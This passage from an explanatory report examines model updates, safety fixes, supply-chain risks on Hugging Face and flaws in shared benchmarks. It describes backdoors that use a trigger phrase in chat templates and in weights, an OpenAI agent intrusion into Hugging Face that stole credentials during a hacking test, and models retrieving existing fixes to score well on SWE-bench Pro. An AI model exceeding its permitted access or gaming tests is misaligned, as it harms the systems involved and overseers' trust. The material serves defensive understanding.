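The third came from a fix. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely token. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that prepares the code for the chips. Without the workaround, a fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The results depended on details such as which operations had run just before, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

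Anthropic normally tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first. Neither step revealed the bugs, partly because Claude often completes a task despite a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, which made complaints harder to investigate. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month.

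Running Claude on several platforms also limited the damage. The second and third bugs didn't affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. But the variety of platforms was also one reason the engineers took so long to understand the reports.

Another decline, in spring 2026, came from the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

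| Change to Claude Code | In effect | What it did to users |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default amount of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that seemed less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A forgetful and repetitive assistant |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The first change was deliberate, and Anthropic explained it to users. The second was meant to clear a session's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug caused it to clear the reasoning again at every later step, so the assistant no longer had a record of why it was doing things. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

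The third change was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later removed the lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Customers who called the models directly were unaffected. The retailer would have noticed no change in its shopping assistant, though its programmers might have noticed one if they used Claude Code. Because the retailer uses its own system prompt, it is better protected against such changes than people who use a provider's app. The bugs of 2025 were in the servers, so neither a pinned snapshot nor its own system prompt would have protected it.

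### Abandoned instructions in Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it produced extremist posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot brought back a set of instructions that xAI had abandoned. The instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. They stayed in effect for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

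Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had first said that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts. This fits the later explanation if the old instructions made Grok more compliant, but he didn't mention the update that caused the change. xAI says it has removed the code and redesigned the system, and it began publishing the new system prompt.

Publishing the prompt had already helped users catch a problem once. In February 2025, they found an instruction in it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed an employee and said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. But if other code adds instructions before the prompt reaches the model, as apparently happened in July, the published version may look normal.

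### Patching a safeguard

If someone reports that a certain way of asking gets harmful answers past a model's safeguards, the provider can change the instructions or filters, retrain a classifier, or retrain the model. These methods differ in speed and in what else they affect.

A new line in the system prompt or a new filter rule needs no training, so it can go live within hours. OpenAI's change to the GPT-4o prompt on that Sunday night was this kind of patch. Such patches are also crude, because a filter that matches particular wording misses the same request in other words and blocks harmless requests that contain it. Even a mild instruction can reduce the quality of unrelated work, as Anthropic's limit on the length of answers did.

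Retraining a classifier takes longer. The provider collects requests that exploit the new weakness and harmless requests that resemble them, trains the classifier on both, tests it, and sets a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. A well-trained classifier can recognise rewordings that a fixed rule would miss. The post-mortems from OpenAI and Anthropic include times for prompt changes and rollbacks but not for retraining a classifier.

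Even an accurate classifier will block many harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. A higher threshold would let most of these through, but also more of the harmful ones. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists effects of silent updates, including refusals of requests that used to work and broken output formats. A broken format matters if another program reads the answer, for example to create a returns label.

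Retraining the model can remove the unwanted behaviour at its source, but it is the slowest method and has the widest effects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update meant to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that the new version reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. It went live on 3 October 2025, seven weeks after the version it replaced. An emergency retraining might be faster than this planned update but leave less time for tests.

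OpenAI returned to the problem of flattery in October 2026, and the side effects are unusually well documented. On 29 October it updated GPT-6 Luna, the main model in ChatGPT's free and Go plans, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports OpenAI's own comparison with the version of 7 October:

| Measure | 7 October | 29 October |
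|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

Higher scores are better. The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The main health score adjusts for length, so shorter answers alone don't explain why it fell. OpenAI knew about these losses when it released the update, and people on the free plan did not get to choose whether to receive it. Releasing it may still be reasonable if users benefit enough from a less flattering model.

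Training against flattery can also make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer when a user supplies evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes this kind of correction from abandoning a correct answer because a user objects without evidence, which is the behavior the training is meant to suppress. For example, an assistant shouldn't change its answer when a shopper merely insists that an order arrived late, but it should when the shopper pastes in a delivery record showing the delay.

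### One fix for everyone

Central control lets a provider deploy a fix much faster once it has one. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day and didn't have to rely on customers to make the repair, as CrowdStrike did. Attackers also can't keep using an old copy of a hosted model after the provider fixes it, as they can with a model that people have already downloaded.

Bad changes spread just as quickly. OpenAI delivered the flattering version within a day to a service that, by the company's count, had 500 million weekly users. An overcautious classifier can start blocking harmless requests from shops, hospitals and schools within the same hour, and none of them can switch back to the previous classifier.

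A retailer on an old snapshot avoids a faulty new model but also misses any safety improvement in the new model's weights. The provider can still protect that retailer through the classifiers, which apply to every snapshot. This is a good reason to put urgent safety fixes in classifiers and filters and to leave changes to the weights for new snapshots, which customers can test before switching. The drawback is that customers can neither pin nor inspect the classifiers and filters that would carry the urgent fixes.

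Disclosure would make this easier to accept. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to a component such as a classifier, system prompt or routing policy within a fixed time. Providers would also have to update their documentation when behaviour drifts past a threshold, and repeat their safety tests when capabilities or refusals change substantially. If the log were public, a customer with sudden problems could check it for a change on the same date. It would also be useful inside the company, since Anthropic didn't at first connect the complaints in August 2025 with its own load-balancing change. A provider might reasonably delay an entry that would reveal a weakness to attackers before the fix was complete.

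The retailer can meanwhile run its own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic checks that block a new model until it meets set standards for safety and performance. To catch changes it can't refuse, the retailer could run the same checks every week and send requests to another provider if the results became much worse.

Such checks will find only fairly large faults. If the assistant gets about 85% of questions right and the retailer draws 200 new ones from its traffic each week, chance will typically move the score by 3.6 percentage points from one week to the next. A real drop of three points would be hard to distinguish from that variation. With 2,000 questions, the typical variation falls to 1.1 points, and the drop would probably stand out. Repeating the same questions every week also reduces the variation. But a fault like Anthropic's misrouting, which involved 0.8% of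 requests in its first weeks, would affect only one or two of 200 questions, so the retailer would probably not notice it.

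## How are downloadable model weights corrected after release?

The small model that sorts the retailer's messages runs on the retailer's own machines, so its publisher can't change it remotely. If the publisher corrects a fault, the retailer has to learn that a new version exists, download it and restart its server to get the fix.

### How a hub stores versions

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder that keeps its own history. It tracks changes with Git, a system programmers use for source code. Each time the publisher uploads something, Git creates a commit, which records the state of every file at that moment. The commit's identifier is a hash computed from those files and the history before them. The name "main" is a label that moves to the newest commit after each upload.

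A program that hasn't pinned a commit checks which commit "main" points to on the hub and downloads any files that differ from its copy on disk. A running server keeps the weights it loaded when it started.

After a publisher uploads a correction, the faulty version stays in the repository's history, still available to anyone who has pinned it. The publisher can delete the whole repository, but that stops only new downloads. Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning a commit, using trusted sources and reviewing any code that comes with a model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) point out in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that nothing enforces this advice.

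### Copies that a correction doesn't reach

Many operators use a quantised copy made by a volunteer instead of the developer's own files. In April 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories. When a developer corrects a model, each volunteer has to convert it again, and some will have moved on to other projects.

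Fine-tuned models, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose, are harder to correct. If the original weights are W and the extra training changes them by D, the fine-tuned weights are W + D. When the developer releases a correction C, the original weights become W + C, but the fine-tuned weights are still W + D. The fine-tuned model's owner can repeat the extra training from the corrected weights if the training data still exists. Adding C directly to the fine-tuned weights would be much quicker, but because the extra training started from the old weights, W + D + C may lack part of the correction or part of what the training taught.

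A merge combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If one of two equally weighted models gets a correction and someone repeats the merge, averaging halves the correction's change to the weights, which may not be enough to fix the problem.

Downloaded weights are often fine-tuned, then quantised, then run by an operator. If only half the people responsible at each stage act on a correction, it reaches half the fine-tuned models, a quarter of the quantised copies and an eighth of the operators.

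Ordinary software has tools that warn programmers when a package they depend on has a known security hole. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. A derived model's tag can identify its parent model, but it doesn't download updates to the parent.

### How far flagged models have spread

Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Some could run malicious code when loaded, some contained unsafe operations that take effect when the model runs, and others had hidden changes to their structure. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face tags to trace models derived from them. They also searched Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

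| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that produce packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The search couldn't cover companies' private code, so the true spread is probably wider. But a mention doesn't show that anyone runs the program. The model with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

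The next most common was a classifier that labels the mood of a text, a task similar to the retailer's message sorting. It had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Protect AI had flagged it because loading its file could run code. A model's owner can usually remove this risk without retraining by saving the same weights in a safer format. Yet only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from the classifier had switched to a safer format.

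Inheritance seems to explain few of the flags. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 (1.5%) have a parent that is also flagged. Perhaps many owners start with a sound model and save their own version in an unsafe format. Protect AI's scans don't cover every model, though, so some parents may have unrecorded flaws.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories to see how programmers load these models. They converted each program into a graph of how data moves through it, replaced the flagged model's name with a common marker, and searched for recurring patterns around the marker. Some programs pass the name directly to a loading function. Others store it in a variable first, pass it through their own function, or load the model only under certain conditions.

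None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. The conditions concerned practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on disk. A search for frequent patterns can miss rare checks, so the result shows only that such checks are uncommon.

The researchers also found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that its flaw could affect, and judged 553 of them unprotected. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard against code in the file. In another 261, the programmer had left out a safeguard or turned it off. That count is probably somewhat too high, because PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has restricted what a model file can do by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Leaving out the safeguard is therefore dangerous mainly on older installations.

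### Which files can do harm?

Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, but those instructions can also start other programs, so loading a malicious file can compromise the machine. Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, holds only the model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them, with no instructions to run.

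A file format is harder to make safe if it also has to describe a model's complete structure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined loading methods that promise security and still restore a complete model. It reported six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious file run code of the attacker's choice. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a machine-learning library that stores a model's structure as plain text, which can still be dangerous if the program reading it can turn the text into running code. The same researchers surveyed practitioners and found that reassuring names and documentation led them to trust such settings more than they should have.

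Some models include their own Python code, which runs only if the operator allows it. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where programmers had given this permission to a flagged model.

Hugging Face scans every upload for known malware and leaked passwords and lists suspicious contents of pickle files. It also uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle, another model hub, doesn't publicly document any such scanning of models from its users, according to Digregorio and colleagues. Scanning is useful, since it produced the list of 16,977 models, but Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disguised pickle files got past current tools.

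Scanners have more trouble with chat templates. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes an experiment in which the templates of 18 models were altered so that a chosen phrase in a user's message added hidden instructions to the prompt. When the phrase appeared, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, their answers were as good as before, so a retailer that tested an altered model on its usual questions would see nothing wrong.

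The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The scans raised no warning. The altered template was ordinary text without malware, and none of the scanners looks for misleading instructions to a model. When the researchers reported the problem, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models, committed to a remedy. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) likewise found that templates and settings files get less protection than weights.

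People can at least read a template. The 180,000 repositories contained only 3,130 different templates, few enough for a hub to review them all. An operator can compare the template in a converted file with the original developer's version, and the researchers published a tool for this. Many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a person has to judge whether a difference matters. That is a lot of work for a hub with thousands of variants, but the retailer has only one file to compare.

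Harmful behaviour can also be in the weights themselves. Someone who controls the training can teach a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. There is no malicious code for a scanner to find, and the safetensors format stores the altered weights like any others. Even extensive testing may reveal the behaviour only if a tester happens to use the trigger or something close to it.

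### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder got into the hub's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and ran code on one of the company's servers. The intruder then gained wider control of the machine, collected credentials for cloud services and groups of servers, and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) stated that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

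Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which the security company Elastic summarises. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets of solutions to hacking exercises. The timeline also corrects the first account, as only one of the two weaknesses allowed code to run, while the other exposed files on the server, including secrets. The code came from a template in the dataset's settings,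 written in the same language as most chat templates.

Hugging Face reported that the container images and software packages it publishes were "verified clean", but for public models it reported only that it had found no evidence of changes. That is weaker evidence than a check of every file, though understandable, since the hub holds more than two million models.

### What would an attacker need to alter a model?

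The simplest way to alter a model on a hub is to get a token that can write to its repository and upload a new commit, which moves "main" to that commit. An attacker could also take control of the storage or databases behind the hub, which might let them alter every model it hosts.

The intruders in July had some of this access. OpenAI's timeline records that on 10 July an agent recovered 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access, all already publicly exposed. The damage these could have done depends on whose they were. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, private networks and code repositories, and downloaded source code. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't prove there was no write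 access. The agents wanted answers to a test, and an intruder who wanted to plant an altered model might have used the same access differently.

Pinned versions and independent hashes would have protected operators against different forms of such an attack:

| What the attacker does | Program that loads "main" | Program with a pinned commit | Program that also checks a hash the operator recorded |
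|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads a new version with a stolen token | Loads it at the next start | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version |
| Replaces stored files inside the hub | Loads them | May load them if it has no local copy | Rejects them |
| Alters the model before the operator first downloads it | Loads it | Loads it | Loads it |

In the second row, the pinned program requests the right commit, but an attacker who controls the storage decides which files it receives. The program may not detect the difference unless it recomputes the hashes. A hash that the retailer recorded on the day it tested the model is a better check, because nobody at the hub can change it. If the model was already bad that day, the retailer would instead need a hash or signature from the original developer, obtained by some route other than the hub.

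### Ways to deliver a safety fix

Suppose researchers find a way to phrase requests that makes the retailer's small model give dangerous instructions. The developer can release new weights, which may remove the weakness from the model itself. The retailer then has to retest the whole model, because the new version may get some questions wrong that the old one answered correctly.

A low-rank adapter is a much smaller download. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, and a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter supplies two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and the other of 16 by 4,096, which are multiplied to give a full-sized table of changes to add to the original weights. The two thin tables hold only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the full-sized one. If the retailer keeps the adapter in a separate file, it can undo the fix by removing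 that file. But the adapter is made for one set of weights, so it has the same difficulty with fine-tuned models as correction C.

An operator can also change the text around the model without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* tested safety instructions in the system prompt and the chat template, using one model from each of seven families. With instructions in both places, the models' refusal rate for malicious requests rose by 12.5% on average. No model refused any of the harmless test requests, but these came from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions that hardly resemble dangerous requests. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a pharmacy's questions about overdoses, would be a harder test.

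Such a change takes minutes to install and can work on fine-tuned models too. It can also backfire. The same paper cites earlier research in which models became more willing to answer harmful requests when the template didn't match the format used in their training.

A separate filter, like the safety classifiers used with hosted models, works with any quantised copy, fine-tuned model or merge because it doesn't depend on their weights. It is probably the best way to get one fix to many derived models, though it needs extra computing and wrongly blocks some requests. The filter also has its own update channel, so if thousands of operators let it update automatically, one bad version can reach them all.

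All these fixes depend on the operator's cooperation. The retailer has good reason to install them, since it doesn't want its systems to produce dangerous instructions, but someone who wants those instructions will keep the old weights or run the model without the filter. Correcting a model after release therefore does little to stop deliberate misuse of its dangerous abilities, so the developer's tests before release matter much more than they do for a hosted model.

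### Is it better if nobody can push a change?

Suppose programs that load "main" restart at random, once every ten days on average. A malicious version removed after three hours would reach 1.2% of them, while a correction that stays up would reach half in a week and 95% in a month. Programs pinned to a specific commit would receive neither version.

An operator who can test each new version is better off pinning a tested one, provided somebody regularly checks for corrections. On these figures, most people who load the newest version miss a short-lived attack and eventually get a lasting correction. But an altered template or altered weights could easily go unnoticed for a month, and the malicious version would then reach 95% of these programs too.

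Hugging Face's investigation shows an advantage of weights that nobody else controls. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but advises other companies to have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an attack. An attacker can use a model without those safeguards just as freely.

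Separate copies of a model give less protection than they seem to, because they share any hidden defect in the original weights. If someone discovers a trigger phrase in a popular model, it may work on thousands of derived models whose owners can't all be found, whereas the provider of a hosted model could fix the defect with one change.

Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable records of known faults in models, which hubs and other tools could pass on to derived models. A loading program could then warn the retailer that its model, or the model's parent, has a known problem. This would alert the retailer to a correction without giving anyone the power to change its copy. The records would have to track each model's ancestry, because a fine-tuned or quantised copy has a different hash from its parent. A warning would also be safer than a refusal to load the model, since refusing because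 of one false entry could shut down every system that uses the model.

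## What happens when many evaluators share the same tools and tests?

Developers test an update before they release it, and careful operators test it again before they install it. A fault in a test can let a bad update through, and if many organisations use the same test, they can all miss the same flaw in an update. The tools that run the tests also receive updates, which can change a model's score even when the model hasn't changed.

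Companies base important decisions on these scores. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, test results inform the company's decisions about safety and which models to deploy.

### The parts of a test

An automatic test of an AI model has four main parts, which often come from different makers:

- The test items are the questions or tasks, usually with reference answers.
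- The evaluation harness sends the items to the model, collects the answers and computes the scores.
- The execution environment is the computer on which an AI agent carries out its tasks, including the installed software and the limits on time and memory.
- The grader decides whether an answer is right. It can be an ordinary program or another model, often called a judge.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness. Hugging Face used it to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open-weight models, and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, created Inspect, made it public in May 2024 and runs many of its own evaluations with it, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

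The institute updates Inspect often. It released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on 20 May and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September, which is about one version every three days if it skipped no numbers. Even a small change can affect scores. Version 0.3.23 doubled the default maximum length of a response from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, according to a copy of the release notes at Safety CLI. A model that had been cut off before reaching its answer could then score higher. If the retailer upgraded its harness and its model on the same day, it might credit the model with the improvement.

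Evaluators can't avoid this by never updating, because harnesses need security fixes too. In Inspect's release notes, the UK AI Security Institute describes a change that restricts how the tool reads files from the test machine. Without the restriction, a program under test might have made Inspect read a protected file.

Version records help evaluators separate changes in the test from changes in the model. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on Inspect, gives each test a label such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when only the way of starting the test is different. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses the example of MLE-bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions, which went from 3-A to 4-B in February 2026. The new version raised the time limit to six minutes per sample, so a newer model might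 have scored higher only because it had more time. The LM Evaluation Harness also numbers its tasks, and EleutherAI's *Releases* lists a change that saves details of the software environment with the results.

### Three evaluators with one harness

Suppose three evaluators check an update for the same dangerous flaw, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose they share a test harness that has a 2% chance of a fault that hides the flaw from all three. The chance that they all miss it rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³, or about 2.1%, which is about 20 times higher.

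A shared harness can still make each evaluator better. Suppose it is so well made that each evaluator's other mistakes fall from 10% to 5%:

| Arrangement | Chance that one evaluator misses the flaw | Chance that all three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate harnesses | 10% | 0.1% |
| One shared harness | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| One shared harness that halves other mistakes | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Two evaluators share a harness, the third has its own | 11.8% or 10% | 0.3% |

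In the third row, every evaluator does better than it would with its own harness. If three companies each tested a product that had the flaw, they would release 0.21 flawed products on average with the shared harness, compared with 0.30 with separate ones. But the chance that all three would release a flawed product would rise from 0.1% to 2%. It would fall back to 0.1% only if the chance of a fault that makes every evaluator miss the flaw were below 0.09%.

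### Same model, different score

The 2% is only an illustration, but real faults in harnesses can be large. In 2024, a correction to how the LM Evaluation Harness read answers to MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, raised a score on the English questions from 0 to 50%. A fault that lowered every score by five points would be much harder to notice than one that produced a score of zero, which is suspicious enough for someone to investigate.

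The Open LLM Leaderboard also had a faulty grader for difficult mathematics questions. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company replaced the grader and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted.

Agents' scores also vary with the machine they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by six percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. That gap can exceed the difference between the leading models.

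Time limits matter even more for some agents. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench when it worked through OpenAI's Codex than through a simpler program called Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. The standard test had mainly measured how quickly each program worked. More than half of all failed attempts under the normal limits had run out of time.

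Scores also vary by chance, so not every change in score between two versions of a test comes from the update. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. To attribute a three-point difference to an update, an evaluator needs several runs before and after it.

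### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Faulty test items can mislead everyone who uses them, whichever harness they run. SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source Python projects by running hidden tests on the result. Because some of its problems were unfair, OpenAI had three experts review each problem in a sample of 1,699 and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Many developers then used it to report their models' progress.

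OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious defects. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

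That comes to about 82 defective problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had also seen certain problems or solutions in training and could reproduce details of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning showed that it remembered the relevant change.

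OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The non-profit Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to the new test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its investigator agents had found 200 broken tasks and its human reviewers found 249, so it estimated that about 30% were broken. According to The Decoder, one task asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two, and OpenAI named no replacement this time.

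Models could also find existing fixes during the test. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to existing fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Evaluators had moved together from one faulty test to another, partly to keep their results comparable, but they didn't always run exactly the same test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of technical difficulties. Epoch AI's own evaluations used 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

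Whether it is worse for a test to be too strict or too lenient depends on its purpose. A retailer choosing an assistant has more to lose from a test that accepts wrong answers. But when a company is checking whether a model is dangerously capable, a test that rejects correct solutions makes the model look safer than it is. SWE-bench Verified was relevant to such checks because, as *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains, the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of one of OpenAI's risk levels.

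### What audits of agent tests have found

Other tests of agents have similar problems. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 using a checklist adapted from other researchers' 2025 work. People and models had reviewed the test and looked for ways to cheat it before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used models to look for defects in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming. The benchmark's makers confirmed 12, including some that made tasks impossible. *Veritas* (2026) checked the official graders of several benchmarks by running them on chosen solutions.

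| Test | Tasks audited | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 28 tasks needed repair | Buchanan and colleagues |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 12 confirmed defects | *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with a piece removed | *Veritas* |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks got different verdicts on identical input | *Veritas* |
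| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accepted a corrupted result | *Veritas* |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because each audit looked for different faults. An audit of recorded failures can find only tests that are too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, so it couldn't show how often those benchmarks wrongly recorded a success.

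In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 16 of the 28 defective tasks had instructions that didn't match the hidden checks. Ordinary software updates broke or partly broke 12 tasks, which relied on packages, websites or online services that had changed since the test came out. An evaluator could therefore run the same test items on the same model a few months later and get a lower score.

Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks, released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved three places, but the overall ranking stayed much the same. The repairs therefore matter more for judging whether a model has passed a fixed threshold than for judging which model is best.

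The same researchers examined 34 tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of them. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters. Drawing on many sources made the tasks more varied, but some still depended on the same few lines of code.

### Models that grade other models

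An ordinary program can't easily grade an essay or a conversation, so evaluators often use an AI model to do it. Some use a panel of models from different companies and take a majority vote. The vote works well only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies. When models judged other models' answers, they tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

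A judge can also favour models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Similarity was measured as (o − e)/(1 − e), where o is how often two models agree and e is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

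Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Their results don't establish why this correlation exists, and they come mainly from multiple-choice questions, where several models might choose the same tempting wrong answer for unrelated reasons.

Later research suggests that tempting or difficult questions explain only part of the effect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. Differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

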